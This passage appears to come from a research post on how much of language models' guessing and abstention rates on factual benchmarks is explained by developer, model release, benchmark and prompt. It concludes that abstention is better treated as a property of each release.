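Nobody has published a full set of results like this, but the real data are enough for parts of the calculation. For the 13 models on SimpleQA Verified, differences between developers account for 51% of the variance in attempt rates. Sorting the same models at random into four groups of the same sizes would give 25% on average, so the 51% is weaker evidence for a family trait than it looks. Another 27% comes from the gap between the GPT-5 generation and OpenAI's four earlier models, and most of the remaining 21% comes from the gap between GPT-5 and its smaller versions.

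In the same calculation for the guessing rates of the 14 models on the original AA-Omniscience, the developer accounts for 46% of the variation, compared with 23% for random groups. So the developer probably does matter, but more than half of the variation is between models from the same company.

Among the eight models with results on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, differences between models account for 97% of the variance in attempt rates. Almost all the rest comes from models that react differently to the two tests, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. The average difference between the benchmarks accounts for less than 0.1%. The benchmark would surely account for a larger share if the two tests had less similar questions and instructions.

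No comparable data exist on the effect of prompts across a large panel of models. GPT-4o's much higher abstention rate on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA suggests that prompts could also account for a large share of the variation in abstention.

Readiness to abstain is therefore better described as a trait of a release than of a family, provided that the prompt and reasoning setting stay the same. The family's record is still a reasonable first guess for an untested model, but it shouldn't replace a test. Even results for a specific release can quickly become irrelevant. Less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* listed it as deprecated and recommended GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Anyone who switches would need to measure the guessing rate again.
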